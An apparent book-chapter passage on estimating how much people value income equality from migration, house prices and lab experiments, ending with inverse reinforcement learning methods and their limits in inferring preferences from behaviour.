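**Controls.** The simplest remedy is to measure the confounders and include them in the score, which assumes that the list of confounders is complete. An analyst can also give every town its own constant to absorb whatever the list leaves out, as the econometrics slides *Week 4* do for a commuter choosing between car and bus. But that constant absorbs everything fixed about the town, including its Gini coefficient, so the analyst can't separate the effect of equality from the effects of the town's other fixed traits.

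Bayer and McMillan (2010), in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, handle this in two steps, using census records for one in seven households in the San Francisco Bay Area. They first estimate an overall score for each type of home from households' choices. Then they explain those scores using price, house size, school quality, crime, neighbours and other features, and treat the unexplained part as quality the data don't show.

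Quality that the analyst can't observe attracts buyers and raises a home's price, so buyers seem to mind high prices less than they do. In the two-town example, this could halve the estimated weight on $1,000 from 0.100 to 0.050, which would double the estimated willingness to pay for equality if the weight on equality stayed the same. Bayer and McMillan correct for this with an instrument, something that shifts a home's price without making the home itself more or less attractive. They build it from features of the available homes. For example, a large supply of similar homes elsewhere holds a home's price down. The correction fails if buyers care directly about the instrument.

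Controls can also remove some of equality's benefits from the estimate. For example, if lower inequality reduces crime, holding crime constant excludes the value of that reduction to residents. That is appropriate if the ministry wants to know what equality is worth for its own sake, but it understates what citizens would gain from the levelling plan as a whole.

The make-up of the population is also hard to control for. Bayer and McMillan found that households would pay a good deal to live near others of the same race. A town whose residents resemble each other may also have fairly equal incomes, so an analyst could mistake a wish for similar neighbours for a wish for equality.

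**Comparisons at borders.** In 1999, Sandra Black compared homes on either side of the lines that decide which school a child attends. Two houses on the same street share shops, air and traffic, so a difference in price should reflect the schools. The method assumes that nothing else changes at the line, but families who care most about schools buy on the better side, so the neighbours differ too. Bayer and McMillan extended the method to allow for this.

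An analyst could make the same comparison at the border between a more equal and a less equal municipality, but taxes and services usually change there too. A deeper problem is that people near the border live among residents of both places, so the comparison holds constant the surroundings through which inequality may affect them.

**Policy changes.** If a reform reduced inequality in one town and changed nothing else, any later change in arrivals would show what equality was worth to movers. The analyst has to assume that people noticed the reform and that arrivals would otherwise have followed the same trend as in similar towns. Reforms that change only inequality are also hard to find, because taxes and benefits change people's own incomes. Under the ministry's original levelling plan, a worker in the poorer half gains 7,000 a year, so she may move into the region for the money. The analyst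 could look only at people whose own income the reform does not change, but the reform may still affect their rents and public services.

The other half of the ratio requires clean changes in income, and even those are rare. Economists often predict local wage changes from national trends in each town's main industries. Ul Alam and colleagues note that with a census every ten years, this method gives one usable change per place per decade.

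**Repeated moves by the same person.** A related remedy, used in research on wages, is to follow the same people over time. Charles Brown tried this in 1980 because comparisons between different workers had given mixed results, apparently often because they lacked data on ability. If a nurse moves three times, her training, ambition and dislike of big cities may stay much the same, in which case they can't explain why she chose a more equal town one time and not another. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changed between the moves. If she moved at 25 for her first job and at 35 with two children, she may have chosen the first town for the salary and the second for a school. People who move often may also differ from those who stay, and the ministry's plan applies to both.

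These remedies depend on different assumptions, so an analyst learns more from trying several than from perfecting one. If a Gini point turns out to be worth about $600 whether the analyst adds a long list of controls, compares places at borders, or studies repeat movers, a single overlooked confounder is less likely to explain the result.

### People on the verge of moving

Even if an analyst could remove every confounder, the estimate might describe only some citizens. When pay rises slightly in one town, only people who were almost undecided about living there change their choice. Ul Alam and colleagues prove that this limits what researchers can learn from location choices about the value of income, even if they could observe every possible outside change to income in each place.

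They want to know how much an additional dollar is worth, on average, to the residents of each place, because a government that moves money between places needs to know where it does most good. In their version with two places, P₁ and P₂ are the shares of people living in each, and z₁ and z₂ are outside changes to income there. Let m₁ and m₂ be what an additional dollar is worth to a person in place 1 and in place 2. The choices then identify only this ratio:

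(∂P₂/∂z₁) / (∂P₁/∂z₂) = E[m₁ | undecided] / E[m₂ | undecided]

The left side compares how strongly people leave place 2 when income rises in place 1 with how strongly they leave place 1 when income rises in place 2. The right side compares the average value of a dollar in the two places, but only among people undecided between them. Larger changes in income don't solve the problem of leaving out settled residents. If a researcher cut a settled resident's income until she was ready to leave, her response would show what a dollar was worth to her at that lower income, not at her actual income.

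The result applies when personal reasons for liking a place can also change what money is worth there. A grandmother who looks after the children gives a family a reason to stay in a town, and also makes an extra dollar there worth less to them. Standard models rule this out by assuming separability, meaning that personal attachments add to a place's score without affecting the value of money. Under that assumption, people on the verge of moving value a dollar as much as settled residents with the same income do, so choices can identify the averages.

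Without that assumption, we can't infer from people's choices whether a dollar is worth more to one person than to another. Suppose one person scores two towns at 6 and 5, and another, for whom everything including money matters twice as much, scores them at 12 and 10. They choose the same town, and would still do so after any change in incomes, even though a dollar is worth twice as much to the second person.

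The two-town estimate is still meaningful. Willingness to pay is a ratio, so it stays the same if money and equality both matter twice as much to someone. The theorem also concerns the value of income rather than equality, but the same reasoning applies to a small change in inequality, which would move only people who were almost undecided. To apply an estimate of $300 a point to citizens who would never leave their town, the adviser has to assume that they make the same trade-off, an assumption that records of moves can't confirm.

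To address this, Ul Alam and colleagues surveyed 2,193 people in the United States in 2024. Each person considered their home town and three other metropolitan areas where they might live in five years. Respondents estimated their household income in each place and the probability that they would live there. They then said where a permanent $5,000 rise in income would help them most, and how large a rise would help them as much in each of the other three places. If $5,000 in Atlanta helps someone as much as $10,000 in Seattle, an extra dollar is worth about half as much to them in Seattle. Unlike a record of a move, this question also works for people who are nowhere near moving.

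Respondents answered again under eight scenarios that changed their income in each place and whether family or friends lived there, with everything else held fixed. A 10 per cent rise in their income in a place raised the odds of choosing it by about 17 per cent. The corresponding measure of responsiveness, 1.69, is within the 1.2 to 3.1 range found in studies of actual behaviour, which suggests that the stated choices responded realistically to income.

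The answers also contradicted separability. Standard models predict that a dollar is worth less where a person earns more. In the survey, a 10 per cent rise in a place's income raised the reported value of an additional dollar there by about 4.5 per cent. Ul Alam and colleagues' explanation is that higher pay attracts people in circumstances where money matters more to them. Another possibility is that respondents found the question hard and favoured the places they liked. They also said that money would help them more where they had family and where they expected to have the most fun.

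A government that used the usual assumptions to set local taxes and transfers would expect a gain equivalent to $111 a year per household. If the survey's measure of the value of income is right, the policy would instead leave households $51 worse off on average.

The survey didn't ask about inequality, but the ministry could adapt it by asking residents to imagine their own town with the same pay, rents and schools but a Gini coefficient ten points lower, and to say what rise in income would do them as much good. This would include citizens who never move and avoid comparing towns that differ in many ways at once. But the answers would be stated preferences, which hypothetical bias could inflate. The ministry could check for this by comparing the answers of residents who are close to moving with the moves they actually make.

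## What migration and house prices show about equality

The adviser's case for the levelling plan began with the claim that citizens keep moving to places with more equal incomes. Economists have looked for this pattern in migration between countries, in house prices and in laboratory games. Some people move towards equality and others move away from it, and most of these moves can be explained without assuming that anyone cares about equality.

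### Moves between countries

Coniglio, Peragine and Vurchio (2023), in *International migration and income inequality*, studied yearly migration between 209 countries from 1960 to 2019, using about 1.35 million observations. The countries people left had an average Gini coefficient of 0.431, compared with 0.414 for the countries they went to. The destinations may also have been richer or closer, which could explain the gap, so Coniglio and colleagues controlled for average income, population, distance, language and the number of earlier migrants on the same route. They also gave each country its own constant, so their main estimates come from changes in a country's inequality over time rather than lasting differences between countries such as Sweden and Brazil.

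When the Gini coefficient of the origin country was 1 per cent higher, about 1.06 per cent more people left. When the destination country's coefficient was 1 per cent higher, about 0.5 per cent fewer arrived. Both results fit the adviser's claim.

The adviser could express the destination result in money, because Coniglio and colleagues start from a choice model. One per cent more average income at the destination went with 0.475 per cent more arrivals, so 1 per cent less inequality attracted people about as strongly as 1.06 per cent more income. When the Gini coefficient is 0.414, a one-point (0.01) reduction is 2.4 per cent less inequality. That reduction is therefore worth about 1,000 a year to someone with an income of 40,000, twice the 500 at which the ministry's plans tie.

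But the results change when Coniglio and colleagues split the origin countries by income:

| Income level of origin country | Change in migration when the origin's Gini is 1% higher | Change in migration when the destination's Gini is 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −2.5% | No clear effect |
| Lower-middle | −1.5% | No clear effect |
| Upper-middle | +1.2% | −1.4% |
| High | +1.7% | +0.8% |

In the two poorer groups, which account for about half of all the migration, more inequality at home went with less emigration. The overall figure of 1.06 per cent therefore combines opposite patterns in the two halves of the data. People leaving rich countries also favoured destinations that were becoming more unequal. The same conversion into money gives about 2,300 a year per Gini point for migrants from upper-middle-income countries and about minus 1,000 for those from rich ones. An adviser that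 learned from the upper-middle-income migrants would recommend the levelling plan, and one that learned from the rich-country migrants would recommend growth.

Moving abroad is expensive, which may explain the results for poorer countries. If inequality rises while average income stays the same, more people are too poor to leave. Staying in an unequal country because they cannot afford to move does not show that people like inequality.

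Surveys can try to set aside the cost of moving by asking people what they would ideally do. Nikolova (2023), in *The Relationship Between Inequality and Potential Emigration*, used Gallup World Poll answers from 1,455,295 people in 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. About 22 per cent said they would ideally like to move to another country for good. When a country's Gini coefficient was one point higher, that share was about 0.3 percentage points lower. Until 2015, Gallup also asked those who wanted to leave whether they planned to do so within 12 months. About 15 per cent did, and their plans had no statistically significant link with the Gini coefficient.

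This seems to contradict the overall result of Coniglio and colleagues, but the methods differ. Inequality within a country barely changed over the years Nikolova studied, so she compared different countries in the same part of the world. This makes her estimate more likely to reflect lasting differences between countries. When she splits the sample by income, the two studies largely agree. More inequality went with a weaker desire to leave in low- and middle-income countries and a stronger desire in rich countries.

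The cost of moving explains Nikolova's results less well than it explains actual migration flows. A lack of money should hold back concrete plans to move more than the wish to move, but inequality was more clearly linked to the wish. She suggests that people may also see inequality as a sign of opportunity. The economists Albert Hirschman and Michael Rothschild compared this in 1973 to a traffic jam on a two-lane road. When the other lane starts to move, stuck drivers are encouraged because they may move next. If only the other lane keeps moving, they become frustrated. Two people who care equally about equality could therefore respond to a widening gap in opposite ways, depending on what they expect for themselves.

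Wishes to emigrate also predict some people's behaviour better than others'. Nikolova cites research in which one in five college-educated people who wanted to emigrate eventually did, compared with one in twenty of those without a college education. Some earlier studies found that emigration rose with inequality, some found that it fell, and others found no relationship. In 2004, Thomas Liebig and Alfonso Sousa-Poza reported that, across 23 countries in 1995, people in more unequal countries were more inclined to leave. Nikolova examined the same countries with her newer data and found a negative relationship that was at most marginally significant.

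### Fleeing relative deprivation

Some of this disagreement may arise because people respond to something that the Gini coefficient does not measure. A person's relative deprivation is how far their income falls short of the incomes above it in the same group. To calculate it, add up the gaps between person i and everyone who earns more, and divide by the number of people in the group, n:

RDᵢ = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ), for every person j with xⱼ > xᵢ

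Adding these amounts over the whole group gives total relative deprivation, or TRD. Only the poorer person in each pair is deprived, so each pair's income gap counts once, and TRD is the sum of these gaps divided by n.

Once the double counting in its formula cancels out, the Gini coefficient is the sum of the same gaps divided by n²μ, where μ is the average income. Dividing one expression by the other leaves nμ, which is total income:

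TRD = G × total income

Stark, Byra and Kosiorowski (2020), in *On the Precarious Link between the Gini Coefficient and the Incentive to Migrate*, show how the two measures can diverge when everybody's income rises. Take two people with incomes of 1 and 3 and three ways in which both could become richer:

| Incomes | Total income | Gini coefficient | Total relative deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
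| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 0.21 | 1.5 |

Doubling both incomes doubles relative deprivation without changing the Gini coefficient. Moving to 2 and 4 lowers the Gini coefficient but leaves relative deprivation unchanged. Moving to 2 and 5 lowers the Gini coefficient and raises relative deprivation. If people emigrate to escape relative deprivation, emigration would rise in this last case even as the country became more equal. The same motive can therefore produce a positive, a negative or no relationship between migration and the Gini coefficient.

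A small change to the ministry's levelling plan could cause this problem. Suppose the richer half ended up with 68,000 instead of 63,000, while the poorer half still rose to 27,000. The Gini coefficient would fall from 0.25 to about 0.22. But for one person from each half, total relative deprivation would rise from 20,000 to 20,500.

Coniglio and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by holding average income and population constant, which makes the two measures rise and fall together. But this also means their data can't show which measure people respond to. That matters because someone can want to escape relative deprivation without valuing equality. Suppose a woman earning 30,000 dislikes having less than her neighbour but doesn't mind having more. Her only neighbour earns 60,000, so she moves next to someone who earns 10,000. Her relative deprivation falls from 15,000 to zero, but the Gini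 coefficient of her two-person neighbourhood rises from 0.17 to 0.25.

It is also unclear whom migrants compare themselves with. A cleaner who moves from Manila to Milan may compare her income with that of people back home, her new neighbours, or both. Coniglio and colleagues found more migration from one country to another when the gap between their Gini coefficients widened, and suggest that migrants compare themselves with people in both countries.

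Nikolova found that in rich countries, inequality strengthened the wish to emigrate most among people with high incomes and good educations. Relative deprivation does not explain this finding, because it is greatest for the poorest members of a group and so should give them the strongest reason to leave.

### Risk and the pay for skill

A preference for more equal countries could also come from caution. Coniglio and colleagues assume that migrants know how a country distributes its income but not where they will fall in that distribution. Moving to an unequal country is then a risk, and a cautious person will accept a lower average income to avoid it.

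This caution has the same mathematical form as inequality aversion. A newcomer might care only about her own income and have an even chance of joining either half of the region. She would still prefer the levelling plan if her satisfaction rose with the logarithm of her income, as welfare does in the logarithmic formula. Her move alone would not let the adviser distinguish her from someone who would give up income so that others had more.

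In 1987, the economist George Borjas explained migration differently, by how much more skilled workers earn than unskilled workers in each place. Suppose two countries each have equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers. Unskilled workers earn 35,000 and skilled workers 45,000 in one country, and they earn 20,000 and 60,000 in the other, so average earnings are the same. A skilled worker gains 15,000 by moving to the more unequal country, and an unskilled worker gains 15,000 by moving the other way. Both have a reason to move even if they have no opinion about equality. Which way most people move depends on who can get a visa, afford the journey and find work.

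Migrants from rich countries favour destinations that are becoming more unequal. Coniglio and colleagues suggest this is because these migrants' qualifications are more likely to be recognised abroad, but they could not test the explanation because their data do not record migrants' skills.

Borjas's account does not easily explain Nikolova's result for rich countries, though, because educated people in an unequal rich country already benefit from its high pay for skill and should want to stay. They may want to leave because they dislike inequality even though they gain from it, which would support the adviser's premise. But Nikolova also notes that inequality often comes with low trust, weak institutions and poor public services, and well-off people may want to escape those. They can also more easily imagine living abroad.

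### What home buyers pay for

Inside a country, people don't need a visa to choose a more equal place. If they value equality, homes in equal areas should cost more than similar homes in unequal ones. Coate (2022), in *Entry level home sale prices and the distribution of income in US zip codes*, found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The blog post *People Barely Care About Relative Income* reprints this short paper with its regression, which uses the July 2017 prices of two-bedroom homes in 13,011 zip codes:

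price = −127,000 + 2,236 × (percentage of income going to the richest fifth) + 0.78 × (median home value)

The share of income going to the richest fifth averaged 46.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a house price about $11,000 higher, or 6 per cent of the average price.

Coate included the median home value to account for schools, safety, taxes and everything else that makes an area expensive. But if people dislike inequality, that dislike also lowers the median home value, so holding the median constant removes much of the effect the regression should measure. A reader makes a similar point in a comment under the post.

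Controlling for the median home value can even reverse the sign of inequality's estimated effect. Suppose two zip codes are identical, with a median home value of $270,000 and two-bedroom homes at $190,000. Inequality then rises in one of them, and because people dislike it, all prices there fall by 10 per cent. The median drops by $27,000 and two-bedroom homes drop by $19,000. For a $27,000 drop in the median, the regression predicts that two-bedroom homes will drop by 0.78 × 27,000 = $21,060. The actual drop is about $2,000 smaller, so inequality appears to have raised their price by $2,000, when it actually lowered it by $19,000.

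Rich neighbours can also bring benefits that have little to do with inequality. Boustan (2013), in *Local public goods and the demand for high-income municipalities*, measured some of these at 102 municipal borders, most of them between a city and a suburb, in American metropolitan areas outside the South. She compared the prices of homes on neighbouring blocks across each border from 1960 to 1980, as the income gap between the towns widened or narrowed. When the median income of one town rose by $10,000 relative to the other's, its homes became about 7 per cent more expensive.

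In data for 1970, lower property taxes explained about 30 per cent of the extra that people paid to live in a richer town, and better schools about 20 per cent. Rich towns can set a lower tax rate because their homes are worth more. They did not spend more per pupil, so Boustan suspects that their schools were better because of the pupils who attended them. At 49 borders in the South, where suburbs often shared a school district with the city, she found no such price difference. This supports the idea that buyers elsewhere were paying for schools and taxes.

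Race also mattered. An extra $10,000 in suburban income raised suburban home prices by about 3 per cent next to a city with the average share of Black residents, but hardly raised them next to a city with almost no Black residents. If the adviser used these prices without checking, it might mislabel the avoidance of Black neighbours as a preference about income.

Boustan studied average incomes, not inequality within towns, but her results point to a serious problem with inferring a love of equality from people's moves. Suppose two towns each have one resident earning 20,000 and one earning 60,000, which gives each town a Gini coefficient of 0.25. One high earner then moves to the other high earner's town for lower taxes, and the low earner there moves to the town she left. Both towns now have a Gini coefficient of zero, but the four people together are as unequal as before. An observer who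 looked only at town-level coefficients would count the high earner's move as a move towards equality, even though she moved to avoid sharing a tax bill with poorer people.

The same evidence weakens an argument in the introduction to the blog post that reprints Coate's paper. The argument is that people must barely care about their relative income, because anybody can improve it by moving to a poorer area and almost nobody does. If moving to a poorer area also means higher tax rates and worse schools, people may care about their relative income and still stay where they are.

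High prices in unequal areas may not show that people like living there. Liu, Lou and Xiang (2024), in *Income Inequality, House Prices, and Housing Regulations*, studied American counties between 1990 and 2017. To isolate inequality's effect on prices, they predicted each county's inequality from its mix of 90 occupation and income groups in 1980 and the national growth of those groups. A Gini coefficient one standard deviation higher raised house prices by 26 per cent. It also led to stricter building rules, 14 per cent fewer homes and 58 per cent fewer building permits over the next decade.

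If the prices had risen only because more people wanted to live in unequal counties, builders should have responded with more homes. A housing shortage can raise prices without any change in what people want. Suppose 100 households want to live in a county with 80 homes. If all the homes are to sell, the price can be no higher than the 80th-highest offer. With only 60 homes, it can rise to the 60th-highest offer.

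Liu and colleagues also found that higher house prices lowered the Gini coefficient, probably because low earners had to move away. An analyst who noticed that some expensive counties were fairly equal might conclude that buyers were paying for equality, when the high prices had made those counties more equal.

### Moving between groups in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how two places differ. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment with 84 participants, divided into populations of 12. At the start of each of 30 rounds, participants chose between two groups. In both, each member had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment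 took three from the person punished.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, report that 93 per cent of participants in the original experiment had chosen the group with sanctions by the last round. Members of that group contributed about 19 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3 in the other group. When they repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories, the results from five of the laboratories met all their criteria for a successful replication.

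These participants chose a set of rules by choosing which group to join, much as Tiebout imagined residents choosing where to live. But they may simply have wanted to earn more, since members of the sanctioning group in the original experiment earned about 51 tokens in the last round and the others 42. The replications fit this explanation. In Zurich, where the sanctioning group had its largest advantage in earnings, nearly 9 tokens, 97 per cent of participants chose it. In Oxford, where the advantage was little more than 1 token, only 64 per cent did. An observer who knew only which group people chose might conclude that they valued punishment, even if they only wanted the higher earnings.

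The groups in that experiment did not differ in how they shared income. *An experimental study on voluntary vs. compulsory provision of public goods* is more relevant because its participants had unequal incomes and chose between two ways of paying for a shared good. Those with high incomes tended to join groups where contributions were voluntary, while those with low incomes preferred compulsory contributions, so each side mostly chose the rule that suited its own finances.

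To find out whether people ever put equality before their own income, researchers have to make the two conflict. Engelmann, Janeba and colleagues did this with 3,020 people in Germany in *Preferences over Taxation of High-Income Individuals* (2023). They randomly gave each participant an income of 20 or 90 and formed "countries" of two poor people and one rich person. Each member proposed a tax of 10, 20 or 40 on the rich member, to be shared by the two poor members, and the researchers implemented one proposal at random. In most of the countries, the rich member could then leave for a place with a different tax, at a cost of 15. The researchers paid some randomly chosen participants according to the outcome.

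Suppose the tax at home is 40 and the tax abroad is 10. A rich person who stays keeps 50, and the two poor members have 40 each. If she leaves, she has 65 after paying for the move, and they are left with 20 each. Staying in the more equal country therefore costs her 15.

Rich participants left much more often when they stood to gain by leaving, though less often than the poor participants expected. Among those who stood to gain, left-leaning people left less often than right-leaning people. The two groups didn't differ when leaving brought no gain, so a general reluctance to move among left-leaning participants doesn't explain the gap.

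This experiment is better evidence of a concern for equality than any of the migration or price studies, because the researchers controlled the incomes, taxes and moving costs. Rich participants may have stayed because they cared about the two people who would lose money, rather than about the size of the gap. They also gave up experimental earnings they had only a small chance of receiving, which is much easier than giving up part of a salary.

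### Against the survey results

Respondents who choose between imaginary societies usually favour the more equal one when everything else is the same. Studies of real choices are much less consistent. The table converts some of the results into how much a reduction in inequality of one Gini point is worth per year to a person with an income of 40,000. The figure for home buyers is instead for a reduction of one percentage point in the richest fifth's share of income. It treats 5 per cent of a home's price as its yearly cost.

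| Evidence | Yearly value |
|---|---|
| Choices between imaginary societies in eight countries | About 400 to 670 |
| Migrants from all countries, Coniglio and colleagues | About 1,000 |
| Migrants from upper-middle-income countries, Coniglio and colleagues | About 2,300 |
| Migrants from high-income countries, Coniglio and colleagues | About −1,000 |
| American buyers of two-bedroom homes, Coate | About −110 |

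These conversions are rough, but more precise ones would not make the signs agree. The disagreement does not show that people say they want equality and then act against it, because home buyers, unlike survey respondents, get a neighbourhood's income distribution together with its schools, taxes and neighbours. The questions also concern places of different sizes. A voter can want a more equal country and still pay extra for a house in a rich suburb, because her choice of house has almost no effect on national inequality but may decide which school her children attend.

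The adviser can truthfully tell the ministry that, for some groups of migrants, more equality at the destination went with more arrivals. It can't present this as a general habit of citizens, because migrants from rich countries showed the opposite pattern. None of these studies supports the figure of 700 a year per Gini point that the adviser used to recommend the levelling plan. To defend such a figure using behaviour, the adviser would need records of moves within the ministry's own country, including each mover's income and skills and the taxes and schools in both places. It would also have to measure inequality across the whole region, not just in each town.

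## How an AI system learns values from behaviour

The logit model treats each move as a single decision, and an analyst has to pick the features and check every estimate. A learning system could instead learn from the jobs, rents and moves of millions of households over many years. The standard method for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. The method works well for decisions whose effects last for years. Its main weakness is that behaviour alone can't show how well people pursue what they want.

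### Finding a reward that fits

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed actions and searches for a reward function that would make them sensible.

To apply the method to a household, the analyst divides the household's record into states and actions. A state is the household's situation in one year, including its town, jobs and rent. An action is what the household does next, such as staying, changing jobs or moving. The analyst needs the probability that each action leads to each new state, because someone who moves may not find work. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The program looks for a reward function under which the household's policy produces as much total reward as possible over the years.

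Because rewards add up over time, the same move can reveal different values depending on how long a family expects to stay. Suppose a family spends $5,000 on moving and then has $2,000 less each year, to live somewhere with inequality ten Gini points lower. If it expects to stay for one year, it pays $7,000 for ten points, so each point must be worth at least $700 a year to it. If it expects to stay for ten years, it pays $25,000 for ten points in each of those years, so each point need only be worth $250 a year. A population register records the move but not how long the family meant to stay.

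In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does. It values every town the same, so it fits a family that moves to an equal town, one that moves to an unequal town and one that never moves.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they turned the search into an optimization problem, in which the reward must fit the behaviour and score well on other desirable properties. They favoured rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best one by a wide margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it comes from the method rather than the evidence. If a family only just preferred town B, the rule would make that preference look stronger than it was.

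### Comparing whole paths

Real households don't choose perfectly, and often no sensible reward function makes everything they did the best option. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving every possible path a probability:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, a whole sequence of states and actions. The vector f_ζ holds the total of each feature along the path, such as income or years in an equal town, and θ holds the weights on those features. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the logit formula with whole paths as the options.

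For example, suppose an observer follows a household for four years. The household starts in town A and moves to town B at most once. After rent, it has $28,000 a year in A and $26,000 in B, and B's Gini coefficient is ten points lower. Suppose each $1,000 left after rent has a weight of 0.1, each point of reduction in the Gini coefficient has a weight of 0.06 a year, and a move has a weight of −1.

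| Path | Money after rent | Gini points below A, summed over the years | Moves | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in A | $112,000 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 28% |
| Moves after year 1 | $106,000 | 30 | 1 | 11.4 | 34% |
| Moves after year 2 | $108,000 | 20 | 1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Moves after year 3 | $110,000 | 10 | 1 | 10.6 | 15% |

If every weight were zero, each path would have a probability of 25 per cent. In this model, the zero reward therefore fits only households that choose at random, so records that follow the percentages in the table are evidence against it.

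To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and calculates the average feature totals those weights would produce. If households in the records spent more time in equal towns than predicted, the program raises the weight on equality. It keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted averages match the recorded ones. Many sets of probabilities would match them, and the formula gives the one that spreads probability most evenly over the paths, which avoids adding preferences that the records don't support. The method is named after entropy, a measure of that evenness.

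Like the simpler logit, the method can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. In the example, each year in B means $2,000 less money and ten points less inequality, so the records show only the combined value of the two, 0.4. The program needs records from other towns, with other wages, to divide that figure between money and equality.

The formula compares whole paths, and this also affects what an analyst infers. Suppose a household can go west to one town or east to either of two, and all three are equally good. The formula gives each town a probability of one third. Some earlier methods assigned probabilities one step at a time, which would give the western town one half. An analyst who used such a method and saw a third of households go west would wrongly infer that people disliked the west. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the problem with three routes between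 two points.

They tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the program learned weights for 22 features, such as road types and turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the program's most probable route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route. A model that always chose the fastest route scored 72 per cent, and the best alternative learning method scored 78 per cent.

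But a program can predict behaviour accurately with the wrong weights. Once its feature totals match the drivers', it does as well as they do whatever their true weights are, because it collects the same amount of everything they might care about. Matching the totals is enough if the program only has to drive like them, but the ministry needs the true weights to judge a region more equal than any its citizens have lived in.

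### When people make mistakes

The maximum-entropy formula allows only for random mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely. Many real mistakes are systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit keeps making the same mistake, and an AI system using the formula would infer a strong preference for smoking.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built two kinds of systematic error into their model of a person. One is false belief, such as not knowing that a restaurant has closed. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. On the thirtieth day, she changes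 her mind and takes the $100.

Moving house takes money and effort at the start and brings benefits later. A family that gives extra weight to the present could plan every winter to move in the spring and never go. A program that ignored this kind of discounting would infer that the family stayed because it liked its town.

In examples from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. For each possible combination of tastes, beliefs and discounting, the program calculates how probable the observed route would be. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations are most likely. Beth's detour is evidence that she prefers the cafe and doesn't trust herself near doughnuts. It could also mean she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't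 know it was closed.

The program can infer that a person prefers the place they chose less often. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. The program put the probability that this person preferred the cafe at 0.59, while a model without such discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes, knowing that both had accurate information and had gone to the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation.

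This is limited evidence that the program infers preferences correctly. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The two figures also measure different things. If every judge had been 59 per cent sure that the person preferred the cafe, all of them would have chosen it. Above all, the diners were invented, so nobody could check what they preferred. Evans and colleagues also want a better standard than human judgment for testing such programs.

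### One move, three explanations

Adding more kinds of error to the model doesn't remove the basic difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into action. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

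Suppose a woman moves from unequal town A to equal town B, and the towns are otherwise identical. At least three combinations explain the move:

| Explanation | Value of living in B compared with A | How she chooses | Plan the adviser would infer she favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chooser who likes equality | +1 | Takes the best option | Levelling |
| Perverse chooser who dislikes equality | −1 | Takes the worst option | Growth |
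| Creature of habit | 0 | Goes where her family has always gone | Neither |

Watching her for longer would not help, because all three kinds of explanation could fit even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible situation. The good chooser fits if the action she would take in each situation has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. The perverse chooser fits if the sign of every reward is reversed and she picks the lowest. The creature of habit fits if all rewards are zero and the planner reproduces her behaviour directly. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the planner does not use it.

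This is a deeper problem than a confounder, which records from a different kind of town could reveal. No new town's records can distinguish the good chooser from the perverse one, because both explanations predict the same behaviour there.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the three constructions are about as short as any explanation that fits. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were. It would have to include, for instance, that people offer different prices for goods after looking at the last digits of their social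 security numbers, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and they support this with examples. They prove that reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. So even if the shortest explanation were realistic, an equally detailed account in which the person wants the exact opposite would be about as short. An AI system therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether movers like or dislike equality.

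Nobody seriously believes that people move to equal towns because they hate equality. That is a good reason to dismiss the perverse chooser, but it doesn't come from the records of moves. Milder versions of the problem are quite realistic. In the two-town example with equal rents, movers valued a ten-point drop in the Gini coefficient at about $6,000 a year, or $600 a point. But the records fit equally well if movers wrongly believed that the drop was 20 points, in which case they valued each point at only $300 and the adviser should recommend growth.

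### Who decides what counts as a mistake

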